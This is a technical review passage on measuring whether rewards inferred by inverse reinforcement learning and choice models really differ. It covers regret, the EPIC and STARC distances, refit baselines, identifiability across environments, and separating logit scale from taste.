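Gleave and colleagues give a simple case in which regret hides a disagreement. One reward ranks three destinations A over B over C, and another ranks them A over C over B. With made-up values, and staying at home as a fourth option, the rewards might be:

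| | A | B | C | Home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March reward | 10 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| April reward | 10 | 5 | 6 | 0 |

The cyclist goes to A under both rewards, so the regret is 0. If A closes, she goes to B under the March reward and to C under the April reward. Measured by the March reward, going to C loses 8 of a possible 9. Measured by the April reward, going to B loses 1 of a possible 6. These fractions, 0.89 and 0.17, average 0.53. The EPIC distance between the rewards, with equal weight on all four destinations, is 0.38 whether or not A is open.

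Regret can also depend on how ties are broken. If a bridge replaces the level crossing, both routes are optimal for the cyclist who minds being late. The cyclist who enjoys the park loses 0.9 if a program breaks this tie in favour of the road, and nothing if it picks the park. The averaged regret is 0.5 in the first case and 0 in the second, although neither reward has changed. Comparing softmax policies avoids the problem, because each reward has exactly one softmax policy for a given scale.

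In a choice experiment, regret can be expressed in money. If a respondent's willingness to pay for small wind farms is two euros in one session and three in the next, the two estimates lead to the same choice unless the surcharge is between two and three euros. At a surcharge of 2.50 euros, the choice based on either estimate loses 50 cents when judged by the other.

### The same best policy from different rewards

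Gleave and colleagues call the two cliff rewards mentioned earlier Path and Cliff. Under both, the agent does best to walk along the middle row of the grid if every move succeeds, so the regret is 0. If the agent is likely enough to slip, its best policy under Cliff is to walk along the top row, accepting a penalty of 1 to avoid the penalty of 4 for falling. The EPIC distance of 0.27, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.85, reflects the difference between the rewards even when the agent never slips.

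Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe exactly how much rewards can differ while sharing the same optimal policies. Besides changing the value of each state, an analyst can give any inferior action any reward that keeps it inferior. Two rewards can therefore have the same optimal policies even if the second-best action is nearly as good as the best under one and disastrous under the other. Rewards that rank all policies in the same order always share their optimal policies, but the converse is false.

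This matters for human data because someone who follows the softmax rule often picks an option that is nearly as good as the best one, but almost never picks a disastrous one. Her choices therefore contain information about how much worse the other options are, which the optimal policy does not.

### When the policies come from training

In a small world the analyst can compute optimal policies exactly. In a larger one she has to train a policy on each reward and hope it is close to optimal. Gleave and colleagues' PointMaze experiment, in which a simulated particle has to get round a wall to a goal, illustrates two ways such training can mislead. The researchers learned rewards by several methods, trained nine new policies on each reward, and averaged the policies' returns under the true reward. They then repeated the training with the wall in a different place.

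| Reward | EPIC distance from the true reward | Policy trained alongside the reward | Fresh policy, same maze | Fresh policy, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | – | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Learned from true values | 0.04 | – | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.07 | – | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| Adversarial IRL, states only | 0.57 | −5.43 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial IRL, states and actions | 0.78 | −5.05 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

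Adversarial IRL trains a policy to imitate the demonstrator while training a reward to distinguish the policy's behavior from the demonstrator's. The resulting policies did about as well as a policy trained on the true reward, but new policies trained on the finished rewards did very badly, even in the original maze. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the rewards were reasonable on the transitions that the original policy made, but not on those that an untrained policy makes. A researcher who ran adversarial IRL on two sessions and compared only the policies trained alongside the rewards could find excellent agreement even if both rewards were useless for training a new policy.

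The last column shows that a policy's return also depends on how well training worked. After the wall moved, policies trained on the preference-based reward earned more than policies trained on the true reward, −5.04 against −6.59. Optimal policies could not produce this result, so imperfect training must explain it. Wulfe and colleagues found a clearer example in their simulation of a ball dodging other balls. Training on the true reward gave an average return of 9.61, and training on a shaped version gave 12.0. The two rewards have the same optimal policies, and the gap arose only because the shaped one was easier to learn from.

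A reward distance can be computed without training a policy, but it does not always predict how well a trained policy will perform. Wulfe and colleagues learned two rewards for a simulated robot arm. Policies trained on one earned a return of 82.3, about the same as policies trained on the true reward, while policies trained on the other earned 32.8. EPIC, computed on transitions from random movement, placed the worse reward slightly closer to the true reward (0.165, against 0.182 for the better one). DARD ranked the two correctly, but its distances of 0.064 for the worse reward and 0.050 for the better one barely reflect the large difference in return.

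More recently, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* found almost no relation between a reward's EPIC distance from the benchmark's own reward and the score of the policy trained on it. The rank correlation was −0.08 on ten manipulation tasks and +0.08 on four other simulated-robot tasks. Successive rounds of redesign improved the policies without bringing the rewards closer to the benchmark's. These results show that the performance of trained policies is a poor substitute for comparing the rewards themselves. They do not show that EPIC fails to track the regret of optimal policies, because training was limited to a million steps per policy, which favours rewards that are easy to learn from, and on many tasks the score measured success rather than return under the benchmark's reward.

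### What a small EPIC distance guarantees

For optimal policies, Gleave and colleagues prove that a small enough EPIC distance implies low regret:

$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \le \frac{16K\,\lVert R_1\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\, D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_1, R_2)$$

The term $\lVert R_1\rVert_2$ is the root-mean-square size of the reward over the coverage distribution. The coverage condition requires that, for every transition and time step, $K$ times the transition's weight in that distribution is at least the probability that either optimal policy makes the transition at that time. If an optimal policy makes a transition with zero weight, no $K$ is large enough and the bound does not apply.

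The Mirage reward is very close to the true reward on an expert's transitions but still produces terrible policies, because a policy optimal for Mirage goes straight to the spot the expert never visits.

Even with full coverage, the bound is loose. In the earlier two-state world, where entering B gives a reward of 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, equal weight on the four transitions gives $K = 4$ and a root-mean-square reward of 0.71. The bound is then about 450 times the EPIC distance. Since regret in that world cannot exceed 10, the bound is informative only for distances below about 0.022, which correspond to correlations above 0.999. The bound can be much looser in larger worlds, because with uniform coverage $K$ can be as large as the number of states squared times the number of actions. The theorem shows that regret vanishes as the distance approaches 0, but if a researcher finds a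 distance of 0.2 between two sessions, it gives no information about the regret.

### Soundness and completeness

Skalse and colleagues object that this bound doesn't measure regret relative to the range of possible returns. Losing 5 units of return is trivial if policies can differ by 1,000 units but serious if they can differ by only 6. They therefore define two properties of a distance $d$ in terms of this range.

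A distance is sound if there is a constant $U$ such that, for any two rewards and any two policies with $J_2(\pi_2) \ge J_2(\pi_1)$,

$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \le U \cdot \big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi) - \min_\pi J_1(\pi)\big) \cdot d(R_1, R_2)$$

In this definition $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ can be any policies, not just optimal ones. If the distance is small, a policy that is at least as good as another under reward 2 is guaranteed to be at most slightly worse under reward 1.

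A distance is complete if there is also a positive constant $L$ such that, for any two rewards, at least one switch of this kind costs at least

$$L \cdot \big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi) - \min_\pi J_1(\pi)\big) \cdot d(R_1, R_2)$$

Two rewards that each assign the same value to every policy must also be at distance 0. Soundness rules out a small distance between rewards that seriously disagree, and completeness rules out a large one between rewards that barely disagree.

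EPIC is not sound, despite its regret bound. Suppose a game has two buttons, and a coin is tossed after every press. Heads adds 10 to the reward and tails subtracts 10, regardless of the button. One player also gains 1 for pressing left and loses 1 for pressing right, and for the other player these are reversed. Each player's best policy is the other's worst, so the normalised regret is 1. But the coin causes most of the variation in both rewards, so their correlation is 0.98 and the EPIC distance is only 0.10. If the toss adds or subtracts 100 instead of 10, the distance falls to 0.01 and the regret is still 1. EPIC's bound still holds because it multiplies the distance by the size of the reward, which grows as fast as the distance shrinks. The range of expected returns across policies does not grow, because no policy can influence the coin.

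Two inferred rewards could be close under EPIC, a distance between reward functions, and still favour different policies. If two routes are equally sunny, a cyclist's choice between them doesn't show how much she enjoys sunshine. If an estimator gives sunshine the same large weight in March and April, the EPIC distance between the two rewards will be small even if they favour opposite routes.

EPIC is not complete either. Skalse and colleagues describe two rewards that are zero except for one action in one state. The first reward is 1 if the action leads to a certain state and a small positive number if it leads to another, and the second reward swaps these values. In any environment, both rewards rank policies by how often they take that action, yet the EPIC distance between the rewards is positive.

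Skalse and colleagues prove that STARC distances are sound and complete, and that any two distances with both properties agree up to constant factors. But the constants $U$ and $L$ depend on the environment and can be large or small, so a STARC distance does not translate directly into a percentage of return lost.

STARC's completeness is consistent with a remark by Gleave and colleagues that no reward distance can give a lower bound on regret in arbitrary environments. The remark concerns a single number meant to serve for every environment, whereas STARC's lower bound applies only to the environment for which the distance is computed. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a world that moves to a random state whatever the agent does. As long as the reward does not depend on the action itself, all policies earn the same there, and the regret between any two rewards is 0. EPIC ignores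 the environment, so it gives the same positive distance in this world as in any other. STARC's canonicalisation for this world reduces every such reward to zero, so all its distances are 0 too.

### How closely the distances track regret

To see whether these differences matter in practice, Skalse and colleagues compared 223 measures on 49,152 pairs of rewards. They generated 192 random environments, each with 32 states and four actions. In each environment, they drew 16 pairs of random rewards and moved from one reward of each pair to the other in 16 steps. They did this to include similar rewards also, since two random rewards are almost always unrelated. They then correlated each measure with the two-way regret defined above.

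| How the analyst canonicalises the rewards | Correlation with regret, standard version | Correlation with regret, transitions weighted by their probability |
|---|---|---|
| No canonicalisation | 0.618 | 0.615 |
| EPIC | 0.778 | 0.823 |
| DARD | 0.782 | 0.831 |
| STARC | 0.856 | 0.856 |

All the figures in the table use Euclidean length both to rescale the rewards and to measure the distance between them. STARC was clearly the best of the standard versions. More than half of its lead over EPIC disappears when EPIC's calculation also weights transitions by their probability, so much of the advantage comes from using information about the environment's dynamics. The test favours metrics that use this information, because it measures regret in the same environment.

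Seemingly minor choices, such as how to measure distance and rescale rewards, could matter more than the choice between EPIC and STARC. EPIC's correlation fell from 0.778 to 0.052 when the distance was the largest single difference between two rewards and rescaling used a weighted version of the largest single value. STARC's correlation stayed above 0.7 with any method of rescaling. However, STARC takes more computation, and Nyanhongo and colleagues regard its reliance on value functions as a significant limitation.

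Even a correlation of 0.856 leaves about a quarter of the variance in regret unexplained, in worlds small enough for every distance to be computed exactly. The rewards were also random numbers, while rewards inferred from people usually depend on a few features. A researcher who wants to know the regret in a small, known environment should compute it directly.

### Which measure suits which claim

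Regret is a suitable measure when a claim concerns one known environment. If a program will plan routes on today's streets, the analyst can say what fraction of the achievable return the cyclist would lose by using March's reward in April. A STARC distance computed for today's streets adds information about how the rewards rank suboptimal policies.

Someone's values should guide her choices even after the streets change, so zero regret on today's streets is weak evidence that her values have stayed the same, as the closure of A and the new bridge both show. EPIC is the more natural measure here because it compares rewards without reference to a particular environment, provided that the data determine the rewards on the transitions it includes.

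Rewards inferred in one environment often do not carry over to others. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, inferred rewards from 100 demonstrations in small random worlds, then measured the worst regret across 1,000 unseen environments. The worst regret averaged 0.18 when all the demonstrations came from one environment, and 0.03 when they came in turn from ten environments that differed from one another to a similar degree. Copying the demonstrator's behaviour from one environment gave 0.15, so a reward inferred in a single environment carried over no better than the behaviour did.

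More data from the same environment would not have solved this. Villin and colleagues split their bound on the regret in a new environment into a part that shrinks with more demonstrations and a fixed part that comes from aspects of the reward that the original environments cannot reveal.

Worst-case regret over a chosen set of environments is a compromise between the two measures. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call a reward ε-transferable if its optimal policy comes within ε of the best return under the true reward in every environment in the set. To measure stability, a researcher can treat each session's reward as the true one in turn and compute the regret of the other reward's optimal policy. For the cyclist, the set might contain today's streets, the streets with a bridge, and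 the streets with the park closed. The researcher should choose this set before seeing the rewards, because leaving out the bridge could turn disagreement into agreement.

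## How much does an inferred reward change when the person has not?

Refit agreement is how closely two inferred rewards match when both are fitted to the same data, or to random halves of it. It is the baseline for every other comparison, because a gap between sessions or people is evidence of different values only if it exceeds the gap between refits. For example, if a cyclist's March and April rewards are 0.3 apart, that gap is hard to interpret without knowing how far apart two fits to the March rides alone would be. Refits can disagree because the estimation program uses random numbers, because the researcher happened to record some choices and not others, or because the data do not fully determine the reward.

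### A new random seed

Programs that represent a reward with a neural network start from random weights and draw random numbers throughout training, all determined by a number called the seed. Kim and colleagues measured how much the seed matters, fitting a separate reward to each participant. Fifty-two pedestrians each crossed a simulated street 85 to 146 times during a single visit. Another 47 people each drove a simulated car along a three-lane road in 44 to 168 episodes, trying to overtake 35 other cars.

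The researchers ran the standard version of adversarial IRL on these episodes, as well as their own version, in which foresight is limited and varies with the situation. They repeated the training two or three times on the same data. For each participant, they then correlated the runs' rewards for all five actions in thousands of situations the person had met. The table gives the average correlation across participants, with the lowest for any participant in brackets.

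| Rewards compared | Street crossing | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| Two runs of the standard method | 0.85 (0.74) | 0.83 (0.42) |
| Two runs of the variable-foresight method | 0.80 (0.71) | 0.87 (0.58) |
| One method against the other | 0.75 (0.65) | 0.86 (0.54) |

At a correlation of 0.80, 36% of the variance in rewards is not shared between two runs, even though the person, the episodes and the program are the same. Yet the variable-foresight method correctly predicted between 64.3% and 65.1% of held-out pedestrian actions in all three runs, so steady predictive accuracy does not show that the inferred reward is stable. Broad patterns in the rewards were also consistent, with both methods giving stepping forward a higher average reward than waiting in every run, however close the cars were.

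Rewards from the two methods should not be expected to correlate much more strongly than rewards from repeated runs of the same method. If differences between runs behave like independent errors, dividing the correlation between methods by the geometric mean of their run-to-run correlations removes the effect of the seed. The corrected correlation is about 0.91 for the street and 1.00 for the highway, so on the highway, changing the method made no more difference than running the same method again. Both sets of rewards could still be wrong, because the methods used the same data and similar networks and may share an error.

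Kim and colleagues also changed the planning depths that their method could choose from, while keeping the seed. The old and new rewards correlated at 0.84, slightly higher than the 0.80 they found when they kept the depths and changed the seed. But runs with the same seed may start from the same random weights, which would inflate the 0.84, so the comparison may not show that the seed matters more than an assumption about how people plan.

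These correlations all compare raw rewards, so harmless shaping may account for some of the disagreement. The standard method learns an explicit shaping term alongside the reward. Within a single run, the rewards with and without this term had a median correlation of only 0.77 to 0.82 on the participants' own moves, which shows how much shaping alone can lower a raw correlation.

Kim and colleagues do not report how strongly the rewards of different people correlate, and readers need that comparison to interpret the study's figures. Everyone faced the same kind of traffic and the same scoring rules, so two people's rewards might also correlate at nearly 0.80. In that case, the rewards would contain little information about individuals.

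Quantities derived from a fit need their own baseline. Kim and colleagues calculated how much each driver's planning depth changed near another car, and this measure correlated at only 0.12 to 0.38 between runs.

### The solver inside the estimator

Many estimators repeatedly solve for the best policy under a candidate reward, then adjust the reward to fit the person's behaviour. If the solver stops at a policy that is good but not the best, the adjustment will compensate for the solver's error.

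In *Inferring Cost Functions Using Reward Parameter Search and Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, Arditi, Kunavar and colleagues tried to estimate how much weight each person put on avoiding effort, measured as joint torque, when standing up from a squat against a backward pull. For each of seven weights from 0.1 to 16, they trained 20 policies with Proximal Policy Optimization, a standard algorithm that improves a policy by random trial and error. They then looked for the weight whose simulated movement best matched the person's.

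A larger weight on torque should make the body's centre of mass follow a more curved path. The averages over 20 runs fit this pattern, but the best run at a weight of 0.5 followed a more curved path than the best run at 1.0. A researcher who trained one policy per weight, or kept only the best, could therefore rank two people in the wrong order. Arditi and colleagues recommend using the averages.

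Even a perfect solver can distort the inferred weights when several policies are equally good. For example, if a bridge replaced the level crossing, the cyclist who minds being late would take each route half the time. A solver that returns a single optimal policy might predict that she rides through the park every day. Since she rides there less often than that, the estimator would lower the park's weight. If the solver chose the road instead, the estimator would raise the park's weight. Softmax policies avoid this problem, as they do for regret.

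### A different sample of behaviour

Every run used the same episodes, so the seed correlations leave out another source of variation. Someone whose choices are partly random will produce different data next month even if nothing about her changes. The cyclist's routes differ in value by 0.9, and she takes the park on 71% of mornings. With 20 rides a month, an estimate of that difference has a standard error of about 0.49 ($1/\sqrt{np(1-p)}$). The gap between a March estimate and an April estimate then has a standard deviation of 0.70, nearly as large as the difference being estimated. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 would take about 490 rides, or two years of commuting.

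Measurement error also changes the inferred reward when the data are physical movements. Movement researchers call the task inverse optimal control and usually estimate weights on a few costs, such as torque and jerk. In *Reliability of Single-Level Equality-Constrained Inverse Optimal Control*, Bečanović, Jovanović and Bonnet (2024) criticise a popular shortcut called inverse KKT, which treats the recorded movement as optimal and picks the weights that least violate the conditions for optimality. Real recordings are never exactly optimal, and earlier work found large errors in the weights when the joint angles were off by 0.1°.

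Bečanović and colleagues' alternative searches simultaneously for the weights and for an exactly optimal movement that is as close as possible to the recording. They tested it on a simulated two-joint arm with noise from 0.1° to 10° on each joint. It recovered the weights well at most noise levels, but at some levels the recovered movement matched the true one while the weights did not. They attribute this to cost terms that rise and fall together, such as joint velocity and jerk. Shifting weight from one to the other hardly changes the movement, so a little noise can cause such a shift. They fitted one simulated reach at a time and expect that fitting several movements together would help.

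### What a convex formulation fixes

In a convex problem, every local optimum is as good as the best one, so a solver reaches an equally good answer wherever it starts. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, argue that psychologists and neuroscientists should prefer convex formulations because these researchers' later analyses depend on getting the same reward again. They return to a method from Ng and Russell (2000), which considers only rewards that make the demonstrated action the best in every state. Among these, it favours rewards that make the demonstrated action better than the runner-up by a wide margin, and it penalises the total size of the rewards, which pushes most of them to zero.

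This removes the variation due to seeds and starting points, although a convex problem can still have several equally good solutions. It does not supply information about the reward that is missing from the behaviour. On a grid of 256 squares, Zhu and colleagues gave the method the complete optimal policy and the exact transition probabilities. The inferred reward had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the true one, and its optimal policy matched the true policy in 94% of squares. Neither noise nor a shortage of data can explain the difference. Where the policy left the reward undetermined, the method's preference for wide margins and few nonzero rewards determined it, and would do so in the same way on every rerun.

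Perfect agreement between refits can be a sign of failure. When a demonstrator pursues conflicting goals in turn, the only reward consistent with all of the behaviour may be zero everywhere. Two sessions would then give identical rewards that contain no information. Zhu and colleagues avoid this by splitting the behaviour into periods with one goal each and fitting a reward to each period.

### Environments that reveal different parts of a reward

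Two datasets from the same person can also lead to different inferred rewards because each one reveals something different about her. Let $e$ be the cyclist's extra reward for the last leg through the park and $L$ her extra penalty for arriving late. With the crossing closed one morning in five, her routes differ in value by $0.9(e + 0.2L)$. Her rides show that this difference is 0.9, so $e + 0.2L = 1$. Both the first cyclist ($e = 0$, $L = 5$) and the second ($e = 1$, $L = 0$) satisfy this equation. Once there is a bridge, nobody is late and the difference is $0.9e$, so rides from that period determine $e$ but contain no information about $L$.

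Now suppose that the first cyclist supplies both datasets, and that when the data fit more than one set of weights, the estimator chooses the set with the smallest sum of squares. From today's streets it infers $e = 0.96$ and $L = 0.19$. From the streets with the bridge it infers that both are 0. She never cared about the park and has always hated being late, but the two estimates make it look as if she used to enjoy the park and then stopped. Fitting both datasets together gives the correct answer, because only $e = 0$ and $L = 5$ satisfy both equations.

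Villin and colleagues describe the general case, in which the information an environment provides about a change in the feature weights depends on how strongly that change would alter the person's policy. On today's streets, swapping 1 unit of $e$ for 5 units of $L$ doesn't alter the policy, so the streets provide no information about that swap. Information from different environments adds up, and the combined data can determine any change that at least one environment is informative about, as well as some that none could determine alone.

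Chance can make the inferred reward change even more where the information is zero. Suppose the cyclist takes the road six times a month, and the crossing is closed on three of those mornings in March and on none in April. An estimator that tries to match her total number of late arrivals will infer from March that she hardly minds lateness and from April that she minds it very much, even though she chose the road equally often in both months. Her choices don't constrain these estimates, so they move as far as the estimator's limits on the weights allow. Villin and colleagues prevent this by discarding the part of each observed total that concerns undetermined changes.

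Adding an environment narrows the set of possible rewards, but not always by much. With 100 rides before the bridge and 100 after it, the standard error of $e$ is about 0.22 and that of $L$ is about 1.7, because estimating $L$ involves multiplying a small difference between the two periods by five. Two researchers, each with such data, could easily report penalties of 4 and 7 for the same woman.

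It therefore helps to choose environments that reveal more about the person's reward. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) prove in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that well-chosen tasks can identify a person's reward quickly. In their scheme, the person chooses in each state whether to stay or leave for a reference state whose reward is zero. The researcher adds a known bonus or penalty for staying, and the person's choice halves the range of possible rewards for that state. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, seven tasks determine all of them to within 0.01. This assumes a person who never errs and who reveals her choice in every state, so real people would take longer.

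Villin and colleagues tested a related strategy with a simulated demonstrator who makes softmax choices. Their program requested demonstrations in whichever of 100 random mazes it predicted would be most informative. The reward it inferred from 20 demonstrations transferred to the full set of mazes as well as a reward inferred from 100 demonstrations in mazes taken in turn. The program often picked mazes whose goals were walled off. When such a maze is otherwise open, the demonstrator wanders at random, which shows that no reachable square is worth more than another.

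### Measuring the baseline

A researcher who wants to compare March with April can measure refit agreement with the data she already has:

1. Fit each month's full data several times with different seeds, and compute the distances between the resulting rewards. These show the variation due to the program alone.
2. Split each month's data into random halves, fit the halves with different seeds, and compute the distance between them. Repeat this with many splits. These distances also include the variation due to sampling.
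3. Compute the distance between a random half of March and a random half of April, again over many splits.
4. Report the distances from step 3 next to those from step 2, along with their ratio.

Using halves in step 3 keeps the amount of data equal. A fit to half the data is noisier than a fit to all of it, so a researcher who compared full months with each other but halves within a month would set the baseline too high and might miss a real change. She should assign whole trips or episodes to each half, rather than single actions, because neighbouring actions are related. If she averages the rewards from several seeds to reduce noise, she should do so in both steps 2 and 3.

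Suppose the rewards inferred from the two halves of each month's data are 0.32 apart on average. A distance of 0.35 between the months would then be weak evidence that the cyclist has changed, while 0.60 would be hard to explain by noise. The same steps work for comparing two people.

Random halves of one month come from the same streets, so comparing them cannot reveal disagreement caused by a change in environment between March and April. If the bridge opened on 1 April, the rewards inferred from the two halves of each month might agree closely while the rewards for March and April differed greatly, even if the cyclist's values had stayed the same. The researcher can then fit a single reward to both months and check whether it predicts each month's held-out rides as well as the reward fitted to that month alone. If it does, the rides give her no reason to think that the cyclist's values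 have changed.

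## Can a change in consistency look like a change in preference?

Two fits to the same person's choices can differ by far more than estimation noise would explain even though her preferences haven't changed. She may only have become less consistent. A tired or distracted person chooses her preferred option less often, and a logit model that doesn't account for this will shrink all her taste weights toward zero.

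### Choices reveal only scale times taste

Let $w$ be a person's taste weights, $x_j$ the attributes of option $j$ and $\lambda$ her scale. With the scale written out, the logit rule is

$$P(j) = \frac{\exp(\lambda\, w \cdot x_j)}{\sum_k \exp(\lambda\, w \cdot x_k)}$$

Doubling every weight and halving $\lambda$ leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so choices determine only the product $\lambda w$, which analysts report as the taste weights.

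Suppose a woman's weights are 2 for a unit of quality and −1 for a euro of price. Her scale is 1 in March and 0.5 in April, when she is tired. With plenty of data, an analyst will estimate weights of 2 and −1 for March and 1 and −0.5 for April, as if she had come to care half as much about both quality and money. When an extra unit of quality costs one euro, she buys it 73% of the time in March and 62% in April. When it costs three euros, she buys it 27% of the time in March and 38% in April, so she even seems more willing to spend on overpriced goods. When it costs two euros, she buys it half the time in both months, because her willingness to pay is still two euros.

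If April's estimates were 1 and −0.25 instead, her willingness to pay would have risen to four euros, so her tastes must have changed. But the analyst could not say which one:

| Scale in April | Taste for quality | Taste for price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −0.25 |
| 0.5 | 2 | −0.5 |
| 0.25 | 4 | −1 |

All three rows predict the same choices. An analyst who fixes the taste for quality at 2 will conclude that the person choosing minds prices less. An analyst who instead fixes the taste for price at −1 will conclude that the person values quality more. *Scale Heterogeneity and Its Implications for Discrete Choice Analysis* (Davis, Burton and Kragt) shows with two real choice experiments that reported weights vary with arbitrary decisions like these.

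A person who chooses consistently can still have a low scale if the model omits factors that influence her choices. *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models* (Hess and Train, 2017) describes scale as the influence of the factors in the model relative to those outside it. For example, if a survey about bicycles records everything except colour, the choices of a buyer who always picks her favourite colour will look random to the analyst.

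### The Swait–Louviere test

In 1993 Swait and Louviere published what has become the standard test for separating the two kinds of change between datasets. If only the scale has changed, one session's weights are all the same multiple of the other's. The analyst checks this in four steps:

1. Fit each dataset separately and add the two log-likelihoods.
2. Stack the datasets and fit one set of tastes to both, with a relative scale that multiplies every weight in the second dataset.
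3. Double the loss in log-likelihood from step 1 to step 2 and compare it with a chi-square distribution. With $K$ weights, this has $K-1$ degrees of freedom. A large value means that the tastes differ.
4. If the tastes pass, fit the stacked data again with the relative scale fixed at 1. Twice the further loss, with one degree of freedom, tests whether the scales differ.

If the test in step 3 rejects equal tastes, the analyst should stop there, because the relative scale is only meaningful as a multiplier on a common set of tastes.

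*Taste or Scale?* (2026) demonstrates the test on simulated choices between cancer treatments by 500 "patients" and 500 "caregivers", who have the same tastes but different scales. The statistic was 7.87 for tastes, which is not significant, and 134 for scale, which is highly significant. Liebe and colleagues applied the test to their wind-farm survey and its repeat. Allowing for a relative scale only lowered the statistic for tastes from 75.8 to 75.4, so a change in consistency does not explain why the weights differed.

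Some studies test only for a difference in scale before pooling samples. *Diverse preferences, different solutions* asked people with Parkinson's disease in Italy and Finland about remote monitoring, and pooled the two samples after finding no significant difference in scale. Two groups can be equally consistent and still want different things, so pooling also requires testing whether their preferences differ.

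Differences within a group can also look like a low scale, so a more diverse sample can seem less consistent than a uniform one. Suppose half of a group has a weight of 4 on some attribute and the other half has a weight of 0. When two options differ by one unit of that attribute, about 74% of choices go to the option with more of it. A logit model with a single weight for everyone would estimate that weight at about 1.05, although the group's average is 2.

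The test also cannot identify why all the weights shrank by the same proportion. If everything in the survey mattered half as much to the woman in April, she would choose exactly as she would if she were tired and her tastes had not changed. Calling this a change of scale is a convention, but a reasonable one, because a change of mind, unlike fatigue, seldom affects all the weights together.

### Willingness to pay, and its weakness

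Scale multiplies the weights on both quality and price, so it cancels when an analyst divides the quality weight by the price weight to get willingness to pay. For this reason, *The impact of psychological distance on preferences for prenatal screening and diagnosis* compares its two samples by willingness to pay instead of raw weights.

The ratio becomes erratic when the price weight is close to zero, and a low scale brings it closer. Suppose the woman's price weight has a standard error of 0.2 in both months. In March, the range within two standard errors of −1 is −1.4 to −0.6, so with a quality weight of 2 her estimated willingness to pay is between 1.4 and 3.3 euros. In April, the range is −0.9 to −0.1, so with a quality weight of 1 the estimate is between 1.1 and 10 euros. Her true willingness to pay is two euros in both months, but the April estimate could easily be double that.

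In the simulated cancer study, too, patients and caregivers had identical tastes, yet their estimated willingness to pay for an extra month of life differed by about 8,000 Canadian dollars, in a survey where no treatment cost more than 20,000. The difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.054). A finding of "no significant difference in willingness to pay" can therefore mean that the estimates are too imprecise to show one.

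When the price weight varies from person to person, the mean willingness to pay can be undefined. Hess and Train point out that this happens if the distribution of the price weight overlaps zero, as a normal distribution always does. Willingness to pay is calculated by dividing by the price weight, so it grows without limit as that weight approaches zero. They recommend a distribution that keeps the price weight negative for everyone. Analysts can also estimate the distribution of willingness to pay directly, but the price weight in such a model still includes scale.

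### Can a model separate random scale from random tastes?

Swait and Louviere's test compares datasets that the analyst has already separated. Some economists have tried to measure how much people within a single dataset differ in scale and how much they differ in tastes. They start from the mixed logit, a model in which each person has her own weights, drawn from a distribution whose shape the analyst chooses, usually normal.

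In *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, Fiebig, Keane and colleagues (2007) multiply all of a person's weights by a random scale factor specific to that person. They compared models with and without this factor on ten choice experiments, whose subjects ranged from medical procedures to pizza delivery. In all ten, a model with random scale scored best on two criteria that penalise extra parameters. The best model had both random scale and random tastes in seven experiments, and random scale alone in the other three.

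Fiebig and colleagues attribute the improvement to a better fit for people whom normally distributed weights describe badly. Some respondents decide almost entirely on one attribute, which a very high scale captures well, and others choose almost at random, which a very low scale captures well. Random scale also accounted for more of the improvement in the experiments on medical decisions and mobile phones than in those on pizza, holidays and charge cards. This would make sense if harder choices made some people less consistent.

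Hess and Rose (2012), in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, accept that people differ in scale but argue that a random coefficients model cannot separate these differences from differences in taste. Choices depend only on the product of scale and taste, so the model can estimate only the distribution of that product. Multiplying a normally distributed taste weight by a random scale makes that distribution more flexible, which could improve the fit even if everyone were equally consistent.

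The test used 17,020 choices by 2,197 people in Denmark, who picked between two routes that differed in travel time and cost. The table gives the log-likelihoods, and a value closer to zero means a better fit.

| Distribution of the two weights | Without random scale | With random scale |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, correlated | −9,654.0 | −9,347.3 |
| Lognormal, independent | −9,462.8 | −9,326.5 |
| Lognormal, correlated | −9,326.7 | −9,323.9 |

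Adding random scale improves the fit by 307 units for one extra parameter when the weights are normal, but by less than 3 when they are correlated lognormals. Many analysts would take the first result as proof that people differ in scale. The product of two lognormal variables is also lognormal, so random scale can't give the distribution of lognormal weights a new shape, and Hess and Rose attribute the small gain to simulation error.

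The fits of −9,326.5 and −9,326.7 come from the same distribution described in two ways, so the choices cannot be used to decide between the descriptions. In one, tastes for time and money are unrelated and people differ enormously in scale. In the other, everyone has the same scale, and people who mind delays more also tend to mind costs more.

Attributing all differences between people to scale can change the estimated willingness to pay. When Hess and Rose assumed that everyone had the same tastes and let only the scale vary, the fit improved by 1,121 units over a plain logit, but the estimated value of an hour's travel time fell from 37.9 to 8.7 Danish kroner. Willingness to pay is a ratio of weights, so a scale that multiplies all of one person's weights cancels out, but an estimate for a whole population can still be wrong if the model makes a wrong assumption about how people differ.

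Hess and Train add that tastes can be correlated for reasons other than consistency. Some appliance buyers respond strongly to both rebates and cheap loans, while others dislike borrowing and want only the rebate. A full mixed logit with ten weights has 45 correlations to describe such patterns. The usual version of the model by Fiebig and colleagues has only one parameter for them, and any correlation in the data will affect it.

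Hess and Rose have the stronger argument, and Fiebig and colleagues acknowledge that choice data do not identify the size of the random component. Their ten experiments are good evidence for using more flexible distributions than the normal, but not for the claim that people differ mainly in consistency. Separating scale from taste requires information from outside the choices. Hess and Rose exempt models that tie scale to something observed, such as the session a choice came from. In *Linking response quality to survey engagement*, Hess and Stathopoulos (2013) tie scale to how engaged each respondent was with the survey.

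### Expertise and declared suboptimality in IRL

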